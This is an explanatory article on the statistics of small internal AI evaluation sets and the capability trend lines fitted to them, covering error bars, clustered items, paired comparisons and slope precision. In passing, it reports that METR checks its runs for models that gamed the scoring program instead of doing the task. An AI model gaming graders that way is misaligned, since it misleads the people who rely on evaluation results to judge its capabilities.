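# What small internal evaluation sets can and cannot say about AI capability trends

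## How does a set of a few hundred items become a trend line?

To evaluate an AI model, people give it a set of tasks, mark its output and report a score. The laboratories that build the largest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, evaluate each new model around the time they release it. So do outside bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that studies how much models can do on their own. Many of these evaluations are small, with a few hundred tasks or fewer. Often a laboratory or its contractor has written the tasks and shows them to nobody else, which makes them an internal evaluation set.

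A laboratory that tests every model it builds on the same evaluation set can plot the scores by date and draw a line through them. This line is a capability trend. It looks like a measurement of how fast AI is improving, with its slope as the estimated rate.

### Items, attempts and graders

An item is one task or question in a set. Items vary widely in how long they take a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 items in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In one, the model has to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. In another, it has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program to do it, which takes a person 56 minutes. Items also come in families that share a source or design. In one family, the task is to construct a crossword, either three squares by three or five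 by five. A model that can do one size can probably do the other, so Kwa and colleagues gave less weight to items from large families.

An attempt is one run of a model at one item. On a multiple-choice question, an attempt is a single answer. On a long programming task, the model writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. Because a model's output is partly random, it can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, so some evaluators run each item several times. METR runs each item six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

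The grader turns each attempt into a score. It may be a program that runs the model's code against a list of checks, a human rater, or a second language model with marking instructions (an "LLM judge"). Programs are cheap to run and consistent, which is one reason so many evaluation sets are about software. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein contrasts this with creative fiction, since it is hard to write code that checks whether a story is good.

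Even automatic grading involves human decisions. For tasks in their collection that allowed partial credit, Kwa and colleagues chose by hand the threshold above which an attempt counted as a success. METR also searches its runs for cases where the model gamed the scoring program instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change the mark. Once the marks are final, a model's score on the set is usually the share of items it passed.

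### Why the sets are small and private

Expert labour is the main expense. Somebody who knows the field has to write each item, confirm that a person can do it, and build the grader. Measuring how hard the item is for people also requires experts to attempt it. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The cost rises steeply with task length, and long tasks are the ones that current models still sometimes fail. When METR enlarged its collection, it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). For a quick look at Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks. The evaluators could not find the limit of the model's abilities with these tasks and wrote that they would need more hard ones. They still judged the results consistent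 with a "roughly on-trend" advance, though they relied partly on background information and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

Another reason to keep items secret is that models learn from text collected across the internet. If an item and its solution are online, a later model may have seen both and could pass from memory, which would raise the score without any gain in skill. Kwa and colleagues withheld most of their tasks for this reason.

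Some skills also have no public test. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model can do the laboratory's own research needs problems with unpublished answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the company's tests of the model, describes an unpublished machine-learning task built around five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. A public equivalent would be hard to build because publishing the insights would spoil the test.

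These are good reasons, but they mean that outsiders cannot inspect the items. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including internal evaluation suites for AI research.

### Eight models and 200 items

In an invented example, a laboratory commissions 200 items on repairing software and analysing data. Each takes an expert about a day to write, so the set is most of a year's work for one person. The items fall into 40 families of five. Programs grade 150 of the items, and an LLM judge grades the other 50, which ask for a written explanation. The laboratory finishes the set before testing any models, then gives it to eight successive models, released four months apart, with one attempt per item. The items, grading programs and judge stay the same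 throughout.

| Model | Month of release | Items passed (of 200) | Score | Value on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 36 | 18% | 16.4% |
| B | 4 | 50 | 25% | 24.2% |
| C | 8 | 62 | 31% | 31.9% |
| D | 12 | 78 | 39% | 39.6% |
| E | 16 | 90 | 45% | 47.4% |
| F | 20 | 106 | 53% | 55.1% |
| G | 24 | 130 | 65% | 62.8% |
| H | 28 | 144 | 72% | 70.6% |

The first step is to turn items into a score by counting how many a model passed. The score doesn't show which items those were. Model D's 78 passes could include nearly all the easy items or a mixture of easy and hard ones, and its score would be 39% either way.

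The next step is to choose a scale, which is easy to overlook because the scores are already percentages. Model B beat Model A by seven percentage points, and Model H beat Model G by the same amount. In odds (passes divided by failures), the gain from A to B is a factor of 1.52 and the gain from G to H is a factor of 1.38, so the earlier improvement looks larger. Neither scale is wrong. Switching from percentages to odds keeps the eight models in the same order but changes the spacing between them, and the slope of a trend line depends on that spacing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this difficulty affects every measure of AI capability. Claims about the size or speed of progress need an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. Lewis holds that AI has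 no such scale.

The next step is to fit a straight line to the scores, usually by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the scores. Here the line rises by 23.2 points a year, and every score lies within 2.4 points of it. Anyone looking at the chart would think the trend very regular. They might also notice that Model G scored 12 points higher than Model F, while each earlier gain was between six and eight points, and wonder whether progress had sped up.

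### Longer scales and published claims

If extended, the line in the example passes 100%, the maximum score, about 15 months after Model H. A single set therefore covers only a few years, and often much less. Rein says in the AXRP interview that researchers used to deal with this by intuitively comparing benchmarks (tests meant for comparing models) from different years, and that METR wanted a proper "Y-axis" instead. Two kinds of longer scale are now in wide use.

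A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work unattended.

A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so that people can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It combines 41 benchmarks using a method published in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

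Both scales still begin with items and graders, and so do the claims that reach the public. The simplest claim is that one release improved on another. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based primarily on one task and on information from Anthropic. A doubling time is how long the trend takes to double the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and METR later found 131 days for models released since 2023. Other claims are about the slope of an index. Anthropic fitted two lines to the AECI, its own version of the ECI, and found the later line between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where it placed the break.

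The boldest trend claim is that progress has accelerated. AP (2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The claim came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as confidential and potentially helpful to other developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

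### Who relies on them

Forecasters rely heavily on these trend lines. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A forecast can simply count doublings. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR starts from a horizon of about five hours and assumes a little less than two doublings a year, which gives somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the same forecaster thought the predictions for software engineering were much too conservative. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* advises readers who worry about AI speeding up its own development to watch Anthropic's index above all.

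Governments learn about these trends through expert summaries such as the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for policymakers. METR's chart is a key reference for that report, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

AI laboratories have also written trends into their own safety rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one such threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company meets it when it observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. The first condition is a ratio of two slopes. Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

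Anthropic's risk reports also draw on internal evidence about capabilities, and reviewers can disagree about what it implies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

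### Three separate questions about a trend

Model G passed 130 of the 200 items, but if the experts had written 200 other items of the same kind, it might as easily have passed 124 or 137. Every score in the table has this kind of chance error. These errors also make the slope uncertain, since there are only eight models to average them out.

A trend line may not measure the same thing throughout. Suppose the laboratory had replaced its LLM judge with a more lenient one after Model F. Part of the 12-point jump would then be due to the new judge, and a set of 10,000 items would show the same false jump with greater precision. Even if the test doesn't change, steps of the same size can mean different things at different points on its scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the step from a three-minute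 to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

Even a precise and constant trend on 200 software and data items may not describe capability outside the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. METR had a similar result when it added tasks that call for judgment to its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

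## How precise is one score from a few hundred items?

Suppose a ninth model passes 120 of the 200 items in the invented example, a score of 60%. It would have scored somewhat differently on another 200 items of the same kind.

### The error in one score

To put a size on that difference, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines an infinite pool of items that the experts could have written, and treats the actual set as a random draw from it. The model has some true pass rate p on the whole pool. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The result on a randomly drawn item then lies 1 − p above the true rate with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, called the variance, is

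p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the draws are independent, their variances add, so the number of passes among n items has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Evaluators don't know the true rate p, so they use the observed score instead. For a score of 60% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.24/200), or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 7 points here, giving a range of 53% to 67%. If the experts wrote many such sets and evaluators built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

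The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. Cutting it from 3.5 points to 1.7 would take 800 items. With 38 items, the number METR used for its quick look at Claude Mythos 5, a score of 60% would have a standard error of 7.9 points and an interval of almost 16 points either way.

### Two models on the same items

Most claims are about a difference between models. In the example, Model F scored 53% and Model G 65%, with standard errors of 3.5 and 3.4 points. If each model had taken a separate set of 200 items, the variances of the two scores would add, and the 12-point difference would have a standard error of 4.9 points. The interval for the gain would run from about 2 to 22 points.

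Both models took the same items, though, and an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The item-by-item results might look like this:

| | G passed | G failed |
|---|---|---|
| F passed | 93 | 13 |
| F failed | 37 | 57 |

The two models got the same result on 150 items, so the whole difference comes from the other 50, where only G was correct on 37 and only F on 13. The difference on a single item is +1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 0.236 across the set, so the standard error of the gain is √(0.236/200), or 3.4 points. The interval narrows to between 5 and 19 points, which excludes zero but still includes the six to eight points that each earlier model gained.

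The benefit of this paired comparison depends on the correlation between the two models' results, which is about 0.5 in the table. At that value, the difference between two models has roughly the same standard error as either score alone. Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that this holds as a rule of thumb on many evaluation sets, at least for models with similar scores. So 0.5 is a reasonable default when nobody has published the correlation.

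Only someone with the item-by-item results can make the paired calculation. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, had only the published scores when re-analysing nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 items. Chandrahas treated the scores as separate samples, allowed for the 36 possible pairings, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) could be chance. A paired test might have confirmed some of them. Outsiders who see only the totals from an internal evaluation set can't run a paired test either, and the set has far fewer items.

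### What a small set can detect

Evaluators can calculate in advance how large a gain an evaluation is likely to detect. By the usual convention, an observed gain counts as detected if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To be detected in 80% of repetitions (a power of 80%), the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total. Detecting a five-point gain with this power therefore requires the difference between two models' scores to have a standard error of 5/2.80, or about 1.8 points. If both models score near 60% on the same n items and their item results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.24/n), so about 750 items are needed. If the models took separate sets, each set would need about 1,500 items.

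With 200 items, the smallest gain that meets the 80% standard is 9.7 points. A true gain of five points would pass the test only about 30% of the time. The typical gain between neighbours in the example, 7.7 points on the fitted line, would pass about 60% of the time. A laboratory that tested each release against the previous one would often find "no significant improvement" in a series that was improving steadily.

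Miller advises writing at least 1,000 items for a new evaluation, based on a worked example in which detecting a three-point difference requires 969 items. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. The correlation of 0.5 that it assumes gives 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. But the example also leaves out run-to-run variation, which would raise the number, so the advice is still sensible.

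Putting two models in the right order is easier than detecting a gain, and Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how much easier in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*. They took large benchmarks that already had item-level results for hundreds of models, drew small subsets of items, and checked how often a subset put two models in the same order as the full benchmark did. For each subset size, they recorded the smallest difference on the full benchmark at which the subset and the full benchmark agreed on the order at least 80% of the time.

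On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 items, that difference was 6.6 points for 50 randomly chosen items and 4.4 points for 100. The best method for choosing informative items reduced it to 4.1 and 3.7 points. By about 250 items, random choice did about as well as these methods, and all of them could rank models two points apart.

These figures require far fewer items than the 750 for five points because they use a weaker standard. Tossing a coin would order two models correctly half the time, and reaching 80% takes a true difference of only 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.80 for the 750-item figure. For scores around 40% and a correlation of 0.5, the formula predicts 5.8 points for 50 items and 4.1 for 100, close to what Yauney and colleagues observed.

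For the eight models in the example, this means their ranking is much more reliable than the measured gain from one model to the next. If the true gain is 7.7 points, a test with 200 independent items will rank two neighbouring models correctly about 99% of the time, but the measured gain could still easily be 2 or 13 points.

### Items that pass or fail together

All of these calculations assume independent items, but the 200 items in the example come in 40 families of five. Call the correlation between two items of the same family r, and the number of items in a family m. The variance of a family's total is m times the variance of one item, plus a contribution from each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs within the family, weighted by r. Compared with independent items, the variance grows by a factor of

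1 + (m − 1)r,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective number, the count of independent items that would be equally precise. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 200 items are worth about 67, and the interval around 60% widens from 7 points either way to almost 12. Paired comparisons suffer too if the differences between models also cluster by family. If they cluster just as strongly, the interval for G's 12-point gain runs from about 0 to 24.

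METR's larger collection has 228 tasks in 79 families, an average of 2.9 per family. Assuming r is 0.5, the design effect is 1.94 and the effective number of tasks is about 117. The effective number would be about 166 if r were 0.2, and 79 if r were 1, when every family behaves as a single task. Families also differ in size, and a few large ones would lower the effective number further, which is why METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size.

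In practice, r varies widely between evaluations. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times as large, so the questions were about as informative as a thousand independent ones. On MGSM, which puts 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, and on the reading test RACE-H it was only 1.1 times as large. By the formula, these ratios imply r of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

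*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on real results. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates and varies the names and numbers. Qiu had a small open model answer these variants, then drew 100 problems at a time from different numbers of templates and recorded how much the score varied between draws.

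| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Share of ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about equally wide throughout, so a reader could not have told from it that the error had more than tripled. Here r was 0.74, and for ten templates the formula predicts an error of 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. Writing more variants per template hardly helps, since going from five to ten lowers the error by only about 2%.

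In the same study, r was only about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs from 12 code repositories. Two repairs in one repository have much less in common than two versions of one problem. A reader of an internal evaluation set therefore needs to know how the families arose as well as how many there are.

A set with few families also gives a poor estimate of its own error. The standard way to estimate that error is to resample whole families many times and see how much the score varies, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) does with METR's public data. This works tolerably with the 63 to 79 families available for each model in METR's newer release, but in the older release some models had attempted tasks from as few as five. Qiu found that with ten templates, nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating r from other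 data and widening the ordinary interval to match raised that to between 93% and 98%. A laboratory that has run a dozen earlier models on the same items already has much of the data for such an estimate, though r can differ between models.

### What repeated runs reduce

Scores also vary from run to run. The causes include the model's random choice of words, differences in hardware and changes in the test environment, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*. The standard error above already includes this variation, along with the variation from item to item. Separating the two shows how much precision an evaluator can gain by running every item several times.

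If each item has its own probability of a pass, x, the variance of a single result is the variance of x across items plus the average of x(1 − x), which is the variance between attempts at the same item. Averaging K attempts per item divides the variance between attempts by K but leaves the variance across items unchanged.

Miller works through a case in which x, the model's chance of answering an item correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs on the same item is 1/6. Averaging two attempts per item cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging six cuts it by five ninths. The cut can't exceed two thirds, however many attempts are made. For 200 items, the standard error falls from 3.5 points with one attempt to 2.4 with six, and it can't fall below 2.0.

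Repeated runs seem to help less on long agent tasks. GPT-5's results varied between runs on only about a third of METR's mid-length tasks. If the chances of success on that third are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, running each item six times reduces the standard error on 200 such items only from 3.5 to 3.2 points. METR's wider data look similar. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the chance of success depended only on a task's length and every run were independent, about 60% of the groups of repeated runs would be unanimous, but 83% were. Some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length, and once a model has failed one of them twice, a third failure adds little information. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, also found more variation than simple binomial sampling predicts, both on competition mathematics and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents.

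Repeated runs help more in paired comparisons, because pairing cancels much of the difference in difficulty between items and leaves run-to-run variation as a larger share of the remaining noise. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and no pairing, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, as does averaging over many runs alone. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

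Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to make every run give the same answer. In the evenly spread case, a model that always gives its more likely answer to a true-or-false question has no run-to-run variation, but the variation between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total error stays the same, and repeating the runs can no longer reduce it.

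Published error bars don't always cover both kinds of variation. Wang points out that those for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 agent tasks, reflect only run-to-run variation. Such error bars are right for predicting the result of repeating the same test, but too short for judging how the model would do on other tasks. If a model gave the same answer every time, they would have zero length.

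### Where the normal approximation fails

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluation sets are often too small for this approximation. The formula fails most clearly for scores at or near 0% or 100%. If a model passes 20 items out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty about how it would do on further items. At 19 out of 20, the interval extends past 100%.

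They drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 100%. For each rate they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 sets altogether, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

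Two alternatives did well. The Wilson interval contains every true pass rate p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the observed score. Its centre is the score the model would have after roughly two extra passes and two extra failures, so the interval can't shrink to a single point. The simplest Bayesian interval treats all pass rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. After s passes and f failures, the true rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to just under 100%.

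| Result | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 120 of 200 | 53.2% to 66.8% | 53.1% to 66.5% |
| 196 of 200 | 96.1% to 99.9% | 95.0% to 99.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because it drew the true rates from the same even spread that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried rates that didn't match this assumption, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. They don't give a number of items above which the normal interval is safe, because that number depends on the case.

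Miller recommends the central limit theorem for evaluations generally, so the two papers give different advice. For a mid-range score on 200 independent items, though, the choice of formula makes almost no difference, as the first row of the table shows. Coverage of 92.5% means an interval is roughly a tenth too narrow, while ignoring families of five items with r at 0.5 makes it more than 40% too narrow. Anyone checking a laboratory's error bars should therefore ask whether they account for families before asking whether they use the Wilson formula. The choice of formula matters more for scores near 0 or 100%, and for small subsets such as the 20 longest tasks.

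The two problems can occur together. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets with clustered items and found that only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each cluster gave intervals with the right coverage, unlike the ordinary formula and Miller's clustered one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) analyses agent evaluations with HiBayES, a tool for layered models of this general type.

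### A hand-picked set is not a random sample

All these formulas treat the items as a sample from an imaginary pool. Experts write the items they know how to write and favour ones that a program can grade. Nguyen and Fithian's definition of a time horizon requires tasks "thought to be sampled from some relevant task distribution", and their analysis assumes that METR's tasks represent real ones. A critic can object that a 95% interval has no clear meaning if nobody sampled anything.

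For someone who cares only about the items in the set, the objection is correct and item error disappears. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are public and a list of famous open problems. A model's proof of an important conjecture matters even though the sample size is one. People sometimes defend very small sets of very hard items on these grounds, since a model can't pass them by guessing. Wang replies that such items give almost no information while every model fails them, and that once models start to pass some, comparing their scores takes ordinary statistics again. A single success can show that something is possible, but measuring a trend requires a success rate.

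A claim about software repair in general is a claim about items outside the set. For such a claim, the interval describes how far the score might have moved if the same experts, working in the same way, had written other items. This is meaningful even though the items were not drawn at random from a pool, because chance affected which bug an expert remembered and which data set was at hand. Much of this chance affects whole families of items at once, which is another reason to count families rather than items.

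The formula can overstate the error for a carefully built set, because experts who deliberately spread items across topics and difficulty levels remove some of the chance variation it allows for. Qiu found that for 40 SWE-bench tasks, adjusting for the mix of difficulty reduced the error from 7.1 points to about 5.5.

More often the interval is too narrow, because it leaves out whatever the experts' choices have in common. If they avoided tasks that call for judgment, ten times as many items from the same people would shrink the interval by about two thirds but leave the bias unchanged. So the interval is more useful for rejecting a claim than for confirming one. A four-point gain on 200 items could be chance even if the items were a perfect random sample. A 20-point gain is very probably real for items of this kind, but a standard error can't show whether it extends to other work.

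## How well can a handful of models fix a rate of progress?

With 200 items, chance errors of three or four points make it hard to measure the gain from one model to the next. A line fitted to eight models' scores averages over those errors, so its slope can be fairly precise even when the individual gains are not measured precisely. The slope's precision depends largely on the models' release dates.

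### The error in a slope

Write t for a model's release date and t̄ for the average date. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the scores. Each model's weight is (t − t̄)/S, where S is the sum of (t − t̄)² over all the models. Early models have negative weights, late models have positive ones, and models near the middle hardly count. If every score has an independent error of typical size σ, the variance of this weighted sum is σ²/S, so

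standard error of the slope = σ/√S.

In practice, analysts usually estimate σ from the residual scatter, the typical vertical distance between the scores and the line.

If eight models are spread evenly over two years, their dates run from −1 to +1 when measured in years from the midpoint, and the squares of those dates add up to 3.43. If each model's score has an independent error of 3.5 points, the standard error of the slope is 3.5/√3.43, or about 1.9 points a year. For the last three models alone, measured from their own midpoint, the squares add up to only 0.16 and the standard error is 8.7 points a year. The 95% interval then extends 17 points a year on either side of the estimate, which is nearly useless when models gain about 23 points a year.

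Models A to H in the invented example cover 28 months instead of 24, which lowers the standard error of the slope to 1.6 points a year for all eight models and 7.4 for the last three. The last three scores rise by 28.5 points a year, compared with 23.2 for all eight. That difference is smaller than the standard error of the later slope, even though it looks like faster progress on a chart.

Even these figures hold only if σ is known. An analyst who has to estimate σ from the same few points needs a larger multiplier than 1.96 for a 95% interval. The multiplier is 2.45 with eight models and 12.7 with three.

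Covering a longer period helps more than adding models within the same period. With sixteen models, the estimated rate would have a standard error of 1.4 points a year over the same two years and 0.7 over four years. Kwa and colleagues met this problem in their early work on time horizons, when nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months but the 2024 models alone gave about three. They responded by writing 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, so that they could add GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The longer series, from 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The new tasks helped mainly by extending the range of dates.

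### Errors that models share

Models tested on the same items share part of their error. If the experts happened to write easy items, all eight models score too high. An error that raises every score by the same amount moves the fitted line up but doesn't change its slope, because the slope is a weighted sum of the scores and the weights add up to zero.

If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, half of each score's error variance is common to all the models and cancels out of the slope. The remaining error is 2.5 points instead of 3.5, and the standard error of the slope falls from 1.9 to 1.3 points a year. In general, a correlation of ρ multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ). Shared error also makes a chart look smoother, but the scores can still all be too high or too low.

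Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He could not say whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but stood by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months.

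The cancellation fails when the items favour early or late models. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The old and new trends included somewhat different models, but METR attributes the change in trend to the new horizon estimates and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

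To allow for both kinds of shared error, an analyst should resample whole families of items, as for a single score, but score every model on the same draw and refit the line each time. The middle 95% of the resulting slopes is the interval. Drawing different items for each model would treat all the error as independent. In the example, that would overstate the error, giving 1.9 points a year instead of 1.3, but it could understate the error if a few families favour all the later models.

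METR uses separate draws for each model to calculate its published intervals for single horizons, as a note by Alexander Barry explains (METR, 2026). These intervals are fine for judging one model, but a reader can't work out the error of the slope from them because they don't show how the models' errors are correlated.

### More items or more models

Even with a perfect test, models' scores would not fall exactly on a trend line. Some models score above the trend because their developers used more computing power or found a better training method. Suppose these real deviations are typically 3 points, and the item error that models don't share is 2.5 points on a 200-item test.

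| Items | Models | Period | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 2 years | 2.1 points a year |
| 800 | 8 | 2 years | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 8 | 2 years | 1.6 |
| 200 | 16 | 2 years | 1.6 |
| 200 | 16 | 4 years | 0.8 |

Writing 600 more items, at a day of expert work each, makes the estimated slope only slightly more precise. Testing twice as many models on the original items improves the estimate as much as an unlimited supply of items would. A laboratory can tell whether it needs more models or more items by comparing the residual scatter with the item error. If the scatter is much larger, the models themselves vary around the trend, and adding items will help little.

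Adding items helps when only a few of the existing ones can separate the newest models. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for models in late 2025. Passing one or two more of those tasks could lengthen a model's time horizon significantly.

### Which models are on the chart

Trend charts often show only models that set a record when they came out. This suits questions about the best available AI, but it favours lucky scores. With an unshared error of 2.5 points, the higher score of two equally capable models is too high by 1.4 points on average, and the highest of ten is too high by 3.8. If the number of close competitors grows from two to ten over two years, the record line therefore rises by about 1.2 points a year even if the models don't improve.

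A lucky record score can also keep later, slightly better models off the chart. Choosing models by a rule that ignores their test scores, such as taking each laboratory's flagship release, avoids both problems. When METR enlarged its collection, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models. It left some out because they were far from the frontier at release and unlikely to change the trend. Eleven of the 14 were state of the art when they were released.

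Successive models from one laboratory share training data and methods, so they are not independent evidence. When one model does unusually well on a set for its date, the next often does too. If each model's deviation from the trend line has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous model's, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on, the standard error of the slope rises by about 30%.

A change of company partway through a series can distort the slope more. Suppose the first four of the eight models come from one company and the last four from another, whose models happen to suit the items and score 4 points higher at the same general ability. This adds 2.7 points a year to the slope. Resampling the items may not reveal the distortion if the advantage extends to most of them.

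The first and last models have the most influence on the slope. In the invented example, a 4-point error in Model H's score changes the slope by one point a year, while the same error in Model D or E changes it by about 0.14. Leaving out H lowers the slope from 23.2 to 22.6 points a year, and leaving out A raises it to 23.9, so the trend doesn't depend on any single model.

Real series can be less stable at the end. Barry's note for METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, had a horizon of almost 12 hours on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones. Almost all of the difference came from five public machine-learning research tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. If Opus 4.6 were the last of eight models spread evenly over two years on a trend that doubles every 131 days, replacing its all-task horizon with the private-task one would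 lengthen the estimated doubling time to about 142 days.

### Curves that fit the same points

Fitting a slope also assumes that progress follows a straight line on the chosen scale. Suppose five models, released over two years, score 20, 24, 31, 35 and 42 on an index, with errors of about 3.5 points. With t in years, three simple curves pass close to these scores: the line 19.4 + 11t, the exponential 20 × 2.1^(t/2), and the S-curve 60/(1 + 2e^(−0.77t)), which levels off at 60.

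| Year | Score | Line | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 24.9 | 24.1 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 31 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 31.2 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 35.9 | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| 2 | 42 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 4 | | 63.4 | 88.2 | 54.9 |

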